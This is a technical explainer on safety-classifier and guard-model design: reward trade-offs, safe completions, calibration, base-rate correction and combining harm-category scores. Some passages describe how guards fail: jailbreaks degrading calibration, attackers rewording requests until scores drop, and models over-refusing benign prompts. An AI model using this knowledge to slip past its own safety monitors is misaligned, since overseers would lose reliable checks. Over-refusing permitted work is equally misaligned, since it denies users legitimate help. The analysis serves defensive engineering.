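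The amount of extra harm accepted for a given improvement in helpfulness also depends on the scale of the two models' scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same weight will accept twice as much extra harm. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones (1 and 2) did worse than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training.

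OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards in 2024. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), this method splits the safety policy into clauses and gives the model feedback on each. Developers have more control than with a single preference score because they can reward the specific behaviour each clause describes.

### From judging the request to judging the answer

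Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that training a model on when to refuse makes it depend too much on how the user phrases a request. They asked OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

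Their alternative, safe completions, scores the answer instead. One model rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another rates its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives can count as helpful. With invented ratings for a question that has both legitimate and harmful uses:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
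| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Explanation with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying helpfulness by safety sets a strict limit only for answers with a safety rating of 0, whose reward is 0 however helpful they are. At ratings between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety. Here, the explanation with risky detail scores higher than the safe one because it is 1.5 times as helpful, and it needs to be only 1.43 times as helpful to offset its safety rating of 0.7.

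OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. The request itself now matters only if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse even information it could otherwise give.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a 1-to-4 scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark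 and safe-completion training rewards refusals that offer more.

Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of this model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained on refusals. They found this model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%.

Its mistakes were also milder. The clearest figures come from comparing GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, with o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models also differ in many other ways, so safe completions may explain only part of the gap.

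Some later work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests that a model answers and those it refuses, but adjusts the model's internal state so that it explains its refusals and suggests alternatives.

### Three decision rules on the same scores

A system can also trade helpfulness against harm after training, by choosing among several finished answers. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, tested whether the decision rule matters when the harm scores stay the same. They used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that supplies 16 answers to each request and human labels showing which of them comply. Llama Guard 3 scored every answer for harm, and a language model scored its helpfulness. Three rules then chose an answer:

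- The safest-candidate rule picks the answer with the lowest harm score.
- The threshold filter removes answers with a harm score above 0.5 and picks the most helpful one left.
- The linear programme, an optimisation in which the goal and the limits are weighted sums, gives each answer a probability and draws one at random. It maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm within a budget, measuring both relative to a standard refusal.

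The researchers also tried other thresholds for the filter. Another language model rated how informative the refusals were, from 1 to 3, counting only the safe picks.

| Rule | Safe picks out of 440 | Refusal quality | Expected unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest candidate | 436 | 1.989 | 0.157 |
| Threshold filter at 0.5 | 284 | 2.021 | 0.180 |
| Threshold filter at 0.1 | 392 | not reported | 0.109 |
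| Linear programme | 419 | 2.107 | 0.155 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the first. The safest-candidate rule picked 436 safe answers out of 440, an unsafe share of 0.9%, but the last column gives 15.7%. The paper calculates the expected share from probabilities spread over all the candidates, so the counts are a better guide to what users would receive. The safest-candidate rule made 4 unsafe picks, the linear programme made 21 and the filter at 0.5 made 156.

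The filter did badly because it treats all answers below the threshold the same. Llama Guard missed 42% of the harmful answers in this set, and an answer that complies with a harmful request often looks like the most helpful one left. As in Rho and Lee's experiment, choosing the best of many answers tends to pick ones the scorer has misjudged. The linear programme still distinguishes a score of 0.01 from one of 0.49, so a riskier answer uses up more of the budget.

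Nguyen and Tran-Thanh write that the best threshold finds 338 safe answers, 81 fewer than the linear programme, and that no threshold could close the gap. Their table shows 392 at a threshold of 0.1, which reduces the gap to 27. They tried no lower threshold, although the number of safe picks was rising steeply as the threshold fell. A threshold close to zero would leave only the safest answers, or none. The linear programme's clearest advantage is therefore that its refusals were slightly more informative, and this depended on the budget. With a stricter budget, it matched the safest-candidate rule's 436 safe picks, but its refusals were barely more informative (2.005 against 1.989).

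The budget limits only the average, so individual answers can exceed it. The programme makes this worse by averaging the logarithms of Llama Guard's probabilities, which understates the average risk. If it chooses equally often between an answer with a 1% chance of being unsafe and one with an 81% chance, the true average is 41%, but the average on the log scale corresponds to only 9%. A user could also resend a request until they get the riskier answer. The researchers suggest always returning the most probable answer where a deployment needs consistent results, but the budget doesn't limit the harm of that answer.

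Every request in the main test was harmful, so it couldn't measure how often each rule refuses harmless ones. A separate test used 50 ordinary prompts and 50 borderline ones about medicine, money, security and law. The linear programme gave the standard refusal to 3 of the 100, while the threshold filter answered them all. On the ordinary prompts, a language model preferred the linear programme's answers to reference answers 93% of the time and the filter's 95% of the time, a difference of one prompt.

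## Checking and correcting calibration

A deployer who sets a threshold of 0.9 often wants the system to act when harm is at least 90% likely. The threshold does this only if the scores are calibrated. Formally, at every score s:

P(harmful | score = s) = s

Papers on guard models usually test a related property, the calibration of the guard's confidence in its verdict. The confidence is s for a verdict of "unsafe" and 1 − s for "safe", so it is never below 0.5. A guard is calibrated in this sense if its verdicts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

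### Measuring calibration

Few texts share exactly the same score, so the usual check sorts labelled texts into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's mean score against the share of its texts that are harmful. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. An invented example with 1,000 texts:

| Score | Texts | Mean score | Harmful share | Gap |
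|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), averages the gaps and weights each bin by its number of texts:

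ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |mean score − harmful share|

In the example, that is 0.02 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.11, or 11%.

Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the texts in the top bin score 0.82 and are all harmful, while the other half score 0.98 and 80% of them are harmful. The mean score and the harmful share are both 0.90, so the gap is 0, though every score in the bin is wrong by 0.18. Small bins can show a gap by chance even when the scores are well calibrated. With 20 texts in a bin and a true harmful share of 50%, the observed share is off by about 9 percentage points on average.

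Errors on "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can also cancel out when ECE uses confidence. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts a harm score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.1, so it is 90% confident in all 200 verdicts. If 80 texts in the first group and none in the second are harmful, 180 of the verdicts are right. The ECE is then 0, even though both harm scores are 10 percentage points too high.

A low ECE also means little when harm is rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.001 has an ECE of 0 but doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier that gives every request a score of 0.02 has an ECE of only 0.019, although it overstates the average risk twentyfold.

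Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), so confident mistakes increase it most. A harmful text scored at 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum before averaging, while one scored at 0.001 adds 6.9.

### Three repairs

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" by a number T, the temperature:

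score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe) / T))

To find T, the deployer tries different values on labelled texts that the classifier hasn't trained on and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. Neural classifiers are commonly overconfident, so T is usually above 1, which pulls scores towards 0.5. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method the simplest and fastest of the calibration methods it tested, and often the most effective.

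Temperature scaling takes the T-th root of a score's odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 3, the new odds are the cube root of 9, or 2.08 to 1, which gives a score of 0.68.

| Score before | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after, T = 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Scaling keeps the scores in the same order and leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so decisions change only at thresholds other than 0.5. With T = 3, a text needs an original score of at least 0.9986 to reach 0.9 after scaling, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 will flag much less. A system with a threshold of 0.01 will flag nearly everything, because an original score of one in a million is enough. A deployer who wants to keep the same decisions has to convert the threshold, from 0.9 to 0.68 or from 0.01 to 0.18.

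Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts the labelled texts by score and replaces each score with the share of texts in its group that are harmful. If a group has a lower share than the group before it, the method merges the two. For example, if five equal-sized groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 5%, 20%, 15%, 60% and 80% harmful, the second and third groups both get 17.5%.

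This can correct distortions that a single temperature can't, but it needs more labelled texts. Merging also gives texts with different scores the same value, so no threshold can separate them. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 can also change. If the fourth group originally scored around 0.3, its new score of 0.6 puts it over the threshold.

Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The deployer gives the guard a text with no content, such as a single space, and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Any difference between the two counts as bias. To correct for it, the deployer divides the guard's two probabilities for each real text by the recorded ones and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

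That assumption is doubtful for a guard model, because an empty text really is safe. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe. If it gives a request a harm score of 0.01, dividing by the probabilities for the space gives 0.99/0.995 = 0.995 for "safe" and 0.01/0.005 = 2 for "unsafe", so the corrected harm score is 2/2.995, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag every request with an original score above 0.005.

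### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the ECE of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and tried to reduce it. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, then used it on every benchmark. These are the average ECEs, in percent:

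| Guard model | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Answers: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
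| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Every guard's original average was above 10%, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor. Six of the nine tended to be overconfident; the exceptions were MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards.

Four of the six guards that judge prompts were less well calibrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.3% on plain harmful prompts and 34.9% on a set containing jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3's was 8.8% and 46.2%. The two sets contain different requests, which may account for some of the rise. WildGuard still classified the jailbreaks well, with an F1 of 92.8, so a high F1 doesn't show that a guard is well calibrated.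 To test guards that judge answers, the researchers compared nearly the same conversations with and without the jailbreak text. ECE was higher with the jailbreak text for four guards and lower for five.

Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on answers for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. It helped even less on prompts. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, where the researchers had fitted the temperature, but its average on the other six prompt sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

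Contextual calibration slightly improved calibration on prompts for five of the six guards but worsened it on answers for seven of the nine. WildGuard's results match the arithmetic above. Its ECE fell almost to zero on two sets with only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set that was 31% harmful. A third method, batch calibration, estimates bias from the guard's average score on unlabelled texts. It worsened average calibration on prompts for all six guards. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags every text with an above-average score, which makes little sense when nearly all traffic is harmless.

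The errors occur partly because some guards judge the prompt instead of the answer. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank answers, which can't be harmful. Its average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) found the same weakness in newer guards. When they moved 250 safe answers from safe prompts to unsafe ones, the share Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 42 percentage points.

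Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated either. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 9.5%, Llama Guard 4 had 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood was more than three times Llama Guard 3's, which suggests it made some very confident mistakes. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE, at 8.75%.

These figures are comparable only within one study. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE at 19.8% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, while Lek and colleagues measured it at 8.0%.

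### Safety-Flag: low calibration error, many misses

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark measures calibration as well as false-alarm and miss rates. Every model receives the same set of items, about 200 from each of seven existing benchmarks. Six general-purpose models chose between (A), flag, and (B), don't flag, and Hu calculated their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. He then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

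| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.9% | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.4% | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.8% | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.5% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 9.0 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not ranked) | 19% | 9% | 12.5% | 5.9 | 3.8% |

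In Hu's study, a single temperature cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in Liu and colleagues' study. This is probably because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same benchmarks, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly applied theirs to new benchmarks. A deployer can therefore expect gains like Hu's only if they fit the temperature on labelled examples from their own traffic.

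Before scaling, OLMo had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five ranked models, but it also missed more harmful items than any of the others. ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. Temperature scaling did not correct any false alarms or misses. It was not enough for Llama, whose scores leaned too far towards flagging. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, could shift all of Llama's scores down.

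Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% and 6%. These figures show where each model errs, but even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE above 0 on each group. If such a model gives some texts a harm score of 0.8, 80% of them are harmful. On those harmful texts alone, its verdict is always right but its confidence is only 80%, so the calculation counts a gap of 20 points.

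The scores also depended on details unrelated to harm. When Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "don't flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on a set of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, so a temperature fitted with one prompt may be useless with another.

When Hu asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10, their answers had a lower ECE than the letter probabilities for all six models, but the letter probabilities were better at identifying likely mistakes. Removing the half of the items with the lowest letter confidence, which a deployer could send to human reviewers, lowered the error rate on the remaining items from 17% to 8% for Gemma and from 32% to 25% for OLMo. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

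### Dedicated guards and the cost of each error

Hu compared the general-purpose models with four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgements because the guards' policies don't cover them.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general-purpose models | 33% | 18% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 9.2% |
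| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 7.6% |

The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of what falls outside them. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Without the results on those overlapping benchmarks, the guards' average ECE was about 13%, close to the average of about 14% for Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the six general-purpose models. The general-purpose models' average false-alarm rate also includes Llama's rate of 85%.

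To choose between moderators, Hu calculated an expected cost per item from the base rate b and the number λ, which states how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

cost = (1 − b) × false-positive rate + b × λ × miss rate

With b = 5% and λ = 1, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. With λ = 10, it is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when harmful content is rare and Qwen2.5-32B in most other cases.

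The comparison leaves out flagging nothing, which raises no false alarms but misses all harm. At b = 5% and λ = 1, flagging nothing has a loss of 0.05, less than half of OLMo's. With Hu's average error rates, OLMo has a lower loss than Qwen2.5-32B only where flagging nothing has an even lower one. The formula also fixes each model at one threshold, although a higher threshold might work better when harm is rare.

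### A second model to check the guard

Some services promise that no person will read users' messages, so nobody can label their traffic or check the guard's decisions. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether a guard's decision is right, using only the text and the decision. They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary text, holding each one out in turn to imitate traffic the second model had never seen.

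Averaged over the datasets, Granite Guardian's decisions were correct 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard's 68% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 69%. GPT-5.4, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, correctly judged whether these guards' decisions were right up to 84%, 79% and 83% of the time, respectively. Because there are only two possible verdicts, identifying a wrong one also identifies the right one, so part of the gain over always trusting the guard may come from using a stronger model.

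GPT-5.4 returned no probabilities, but smaller models the researchers fine-tuned for the task did. Their ECE on held-out datasets ranged from 20.6% to 29.8%, too high to use the average probability as an estimate of the guard's accuracy. The paper also describes fitting temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but reports ECE only for the uncorrected probabilities.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The three guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of all the test texts. By accepting only the decisions that the best second model ranked highest, a deployer could keep 24% to 36% of all decisions with an error rate of 10%. However, the researchers used the test labels to find those cut-offs. A service that can't label its traffic would have to choose them without knowing the resulting error rate.

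### Correcting for a different base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes wrong when the share of harmful requests changes. Lek and colleagues' guard makes this explicit. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, and it turns the ratio into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters, with b for the base rate:

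P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first bracket compares how often harmful and harmless texts get the score s. If that stays the same, moving from a base rate of b₀ in the calibration data to b₁ in real traffic changes only the second bracket:

new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half of the calibration data was harmful, b₀ / (1 − b₀) is 1. If one request in a thousand is harmful in deployment, b₁ / (1 − b₁) is 1/999. The new odds are 9/999, or about 0.009, so the chance that the request is harmful is about 0.9%.

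| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Chance of harm if 10% of traffic is harmful | If 1% is | If 0.1% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Any threshold tuned on a benchmark depends on the share of harmful texts in that benchmark. If scores are calibrated on a balanced benchmark, a threshold of 0.5 separates texts that are probably harmful from those that probably aren't. But in traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, a request that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be harmful than a random one. The deployer would need a threshold of 0.999 to act only on requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

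The base rate also affects published calibration figures. The prompt sets in Liu and colleagues' study range from 13% to 100% harmful. A guard that gives the same text the same score in every set can't be calibrated on all of them, so some of the measured error comes from the choice of benchmarks.

The correction requires an estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get when harm is rare. If a deployer labels 20,000 random requests and finds 20 harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.15%. Calibration errors in the highest scores matter more. If texts scored at 0.999 are harmful only 99% of the time on the benchmark, their chance of harm in service is 9%, rather than the 50% implied by a score of 0.999. A benchmark of 1,400 items, like Hu's, is too small to distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably.

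### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that harmful requests in deployment have the same distribution of scores as harmful texts in the calibration data, and likewise for harmless ones. New kinds of content break this assumption. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 2.5% on one set of answers and 26.6% on another, and a single adjustment for the base rate can't be right for both. If ordinary harmless requests score lower than the suspicious-looking harmless requests in a benchmark, the correction will also understate the chance that a high-scoring request is harmful.

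The same problem can arise with requests in another language. Hu's items are all in English, so they don't show what a score of 0.9 means for a request in Hindi. A deployer needs labelled examples in each major language and may need a separate correction for each.

Attackers who adapt can change what a low score means. Suppose 2% of harmful texts and 90% of harmless ones score below 0.1 in the calibration data. If attackers keep rewording their requests until 60% of them score below 0.1, the odds that a low-scoring text is harmful are 30 times what the formula gives. The base rate may not have changed, so updating it would not reveal the problem.

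## Combining scores across harm categories

When a classifier returns a separate score for each harm category, the service needs a rule for combining them into one decision, even if the scores are well calibrated. Suppose a service with a threshold of 0.5 receives two requests. Request A scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 in three minor categories. Request B scores 0.03 in a category for attacks that could kill many people. Both score 0 in every other category.

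In this table, s is a category's score, t is a threshold, and w is a severity weight (1 for a minor category, 100 for the mass-casualty one).

| Rule | Formula | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Refuse if any s ≥ its own t | Passes if t = 0.5 | Refused if t = 0.02 |
| Maximum | max s | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Sum | Σ s | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − Π(1 − s) | 0.79 | 0.03 |
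| Severity-weighted sum | Σ w·s | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Learned combination | Weights fitted to labelled examples | Depends on the labels | Depends on the labels |

At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum lets both requests through, while the sum and noisy-OR refuse A and let B through. Only separate thresholds and the severity-weighted sum can refuse B without also refusing A. The weighted sum needs a new threshold because its scale no longer runs from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 1 it would refuse both requests, and at 2 it would refuse only B.

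### What each rule assumes about overlap

The maximum, the sum and noisy-OR can all serve as estimates of the chance that a request violates at least one category. Each is exact under a different assumption about how the categories relate. Take calibrated scores of 0.4 and 0.3 in two categories:

| Relation between the categories | Example | Chance of at least one violation | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
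| One contains the other | Hate, and hateful threats | 0.40 | Maximum |
| Independent | Sexual content, and copyright | 0.58 | Noisy-OR |
| Never both | A chemical wanted either for a poison or for an explosive | 0.70 | Sum |

The true chance that request A breaks at least one rule could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1, so we can't tell from the three scores whether it is above 0.5. Noisy-OR gives 0.79 by assuming that breaking one rule makes A no more likely to break the others. If the only doubt is whether the user is joking, A breaks either all three rules or none, so the chance is at most 0.45 and noisy-OR overestimates it by counting one harm three times.

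Such overlap is common. Microsoft lists bullying under three of Azure's four categories (hate, violence and self-harm), so a single insult can raise three scores. OpenAI defines "hate/threatening" as hate that also includes violence or serious harm, so every violation of it is also a violation of "hate". If a text scores 0.4 in both, noisy-OR gives 0.64, but the correct combined score is 0.4.

Scores can overlap even more than the categories do. For Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), human raters found more than one type of harm in 141 of about 1,800 harmful test texts. GPT-4, which Google tested for comparison, also classified 76% of the hate speech as harassment. One remedy is to group related categories, take the maximum within each group and apply noisy-OR across the groups. If A's first two categories form one group, its score falls from 0.79 to 0.64. *Aegis2.0* (2025) also groups categories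 into broader themes, but only to measure how often its guard models identify the right kind of harm.

The sum and noisy-OR also turn many small scores into a large one. A harmless text that scores 0.06 in each of 13 categories gets 0.78 from the sum and 0.55 from noisy-OR. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how finely the policy divides harm. If a developer splits one category into two that never apply together, a score of 0.6 can become two scores of 0.3, so the maximum falls to 0.3 and the request passes.

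Adding severity levels is harder to defend than adding probabilities, since three minor harms needn't equal one serious harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) therefore uses the highest severity in any category and reports the number of categories separately. Averaging can be even worse. According to its *Azure Content Safety* page, Mozilla.ai's library lets a deployer use either the maximum or the average of Azure's four severities. If the deployer uses the average with the default threshold of 2, the library accepts a text with the top severity of 7 for violence and 0 in the other categories, because the average is only 1.75.

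Some systems use one rule to flag answers and another to rank them. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a jury scores medical AI answers on seven dimensions, and an answer is critical if its median score on any dimension reaches 0.4. A weighted sum then ranks the answers that aren't critical. Request A would be critical under the first rule because two of its scores reach 0.4.

### How false positives build up

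If one category is enough to trigger a refusal, every category adds its own false alarms. Suppose K categories each flag a share f of harmless requests, independently of one another. A harmless request passes only if all K categories let it through, so:

total false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^K

With twelve categories at 0.5% each, the total is 1 − 0.995^12, or 5.8%. On a service with 999,000 harmless requests a day, that is about 58,000 false alarms, compared with 5,000 for a single category. To find the rate that each category can afford, solve for f:

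f = 1 − (1 − total)^(1/K)

To keep the total false-positive rate at 0.5%, each category can wrongly flag only about 0.04% of harmless requests, or one in 2,400. If each category's scores follow the bell curves used earlier to illustrate the threshold trade-off, the share of harmful requests it catches falls from 85% to 61%.

Real categories aren't independent, because the same suspicious-looking requests tend to set off several of them. Suppose twelve categories each flag 0.5% of harmless requests, and all these false alarms fall on the 5% of harmless requests that mention something sensitive. Each category then flags 10% of that group. If the categories are independent within the group, together they flag 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, of it, which is 3.6% of all harmless requests. If the false alarms all fall on 1% of harmless requests, the total is only 1%. The total can never be below the rate of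 the worst single category (0.5%) or above the sum of the rates (6%). A deployer can measure it by counting the harmless requests that at least one category flags.

By the same formula, adding a thirteenth independent category at 0.5% raises the total from 5.8% to 6.3%, or about 4,700 more false alarms a day, even if no existing threshold changes. OpenAI's moderation service had 11 categories when Meta tested it for *Llama Guard* in 2023. It now has 13, and the two new ones cover advice on illicit acts, such as how to shoplift. A deployer who switched to the newer model and refused whatever it flagged would have started refusing requests for such advice without changing any setting.

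Combining categories also hides some mistakes, because a guard that flags a harmful text for the wrong reason still gets the overall verdict right. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that reads a list of policies and gives a verdict on each. Its F1 was 88.2 when they scored only whether a text broke any policy, but 80.1 when they scored each policy separately. Some of the gap may come from the different mix of violations in the two counts.

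OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text under policies the deployer writes. It uses a stricter test, counting an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The larger model passed 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal system 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies may be much higher. A judge that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, gets all ten right only 48% of the time. Errors about the category matter little if every category has the same threshold, but a great deal if a severe category has a stricter one.

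### How named systems combine categories

| System | What it returns | How the categories combine | What the deployer can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | A score and a flag for each of 13 categories | The overall flag is on if any category's flag is on | Own thresholds on the scores |
| Azure | A severity level in each of four categories | Azure blocks a text if any category reaches its threshold | A threshold for each category |
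| Llama Guard | One verdict and the violated categories | Inside the model | Which categories the prompt lists |
| ShieldGemma | A probability for each type of harm | The maximum, in Google's tests | A threshold for each type of harm |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Inside the model | Whether "controversial" counts as unsafe |

A score of 0 from OpenAI's moderation model can mean that the model did not evaluate the input for that category. Seven of the 13 categories, including sexual content involving minors, apply only to text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven. Any rule that combines the scores will treat those zeros as evidence that the image is safe.

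Llama Guard gives one verdict covering all the harm categories listed in its prompt, while ShieldGemma gives a separate yes-or-no verdict for each type of harm. Meta trained the original Llama Guard to consider only the listed categories, partly by deleting violated categories from training prompts and changing the label to "safe". A deployer can therefore drop a category by leaving it out of the prompt. A deployer can also get separate verdicts from Llama Guard by listing one category at a time, but must then run the model once per category.

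Qwen3Guard applies one strictness setting to all its harm categories. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, with a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the largest model's F1 was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Strict mode did better on the Aegis test set, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. A deployer who wants to be strict about violence and loose about copyright could treat "controversial" content as unsafe only when the model labels it as violence, but the results would depend on how accurately the model labels categories.

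### Separate thresholds for each category

A shared threshold is a special case of separate ones, so the best separate thresholds always do at least as well on the data used to choose them. Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) prove a related result outside safety in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*. After a model that uses little compute classifies a text, the optimal rule for whether to consult one that uses more has a different confidence threshold for each class.

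Deployers don't always control the thresholds. OpenAI sets the thresholds behind its flags and doesn't return them. In a thread on its developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked how to be stricter about some categories than others, and a reply noted that without the thresholds developers could only guess. A deployer who uses Mozilla.ai's library can add a stricter threshold, but no setting lets through a text that OpenAI has flagged. On Azure, deployers choose the thresholds but need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off.

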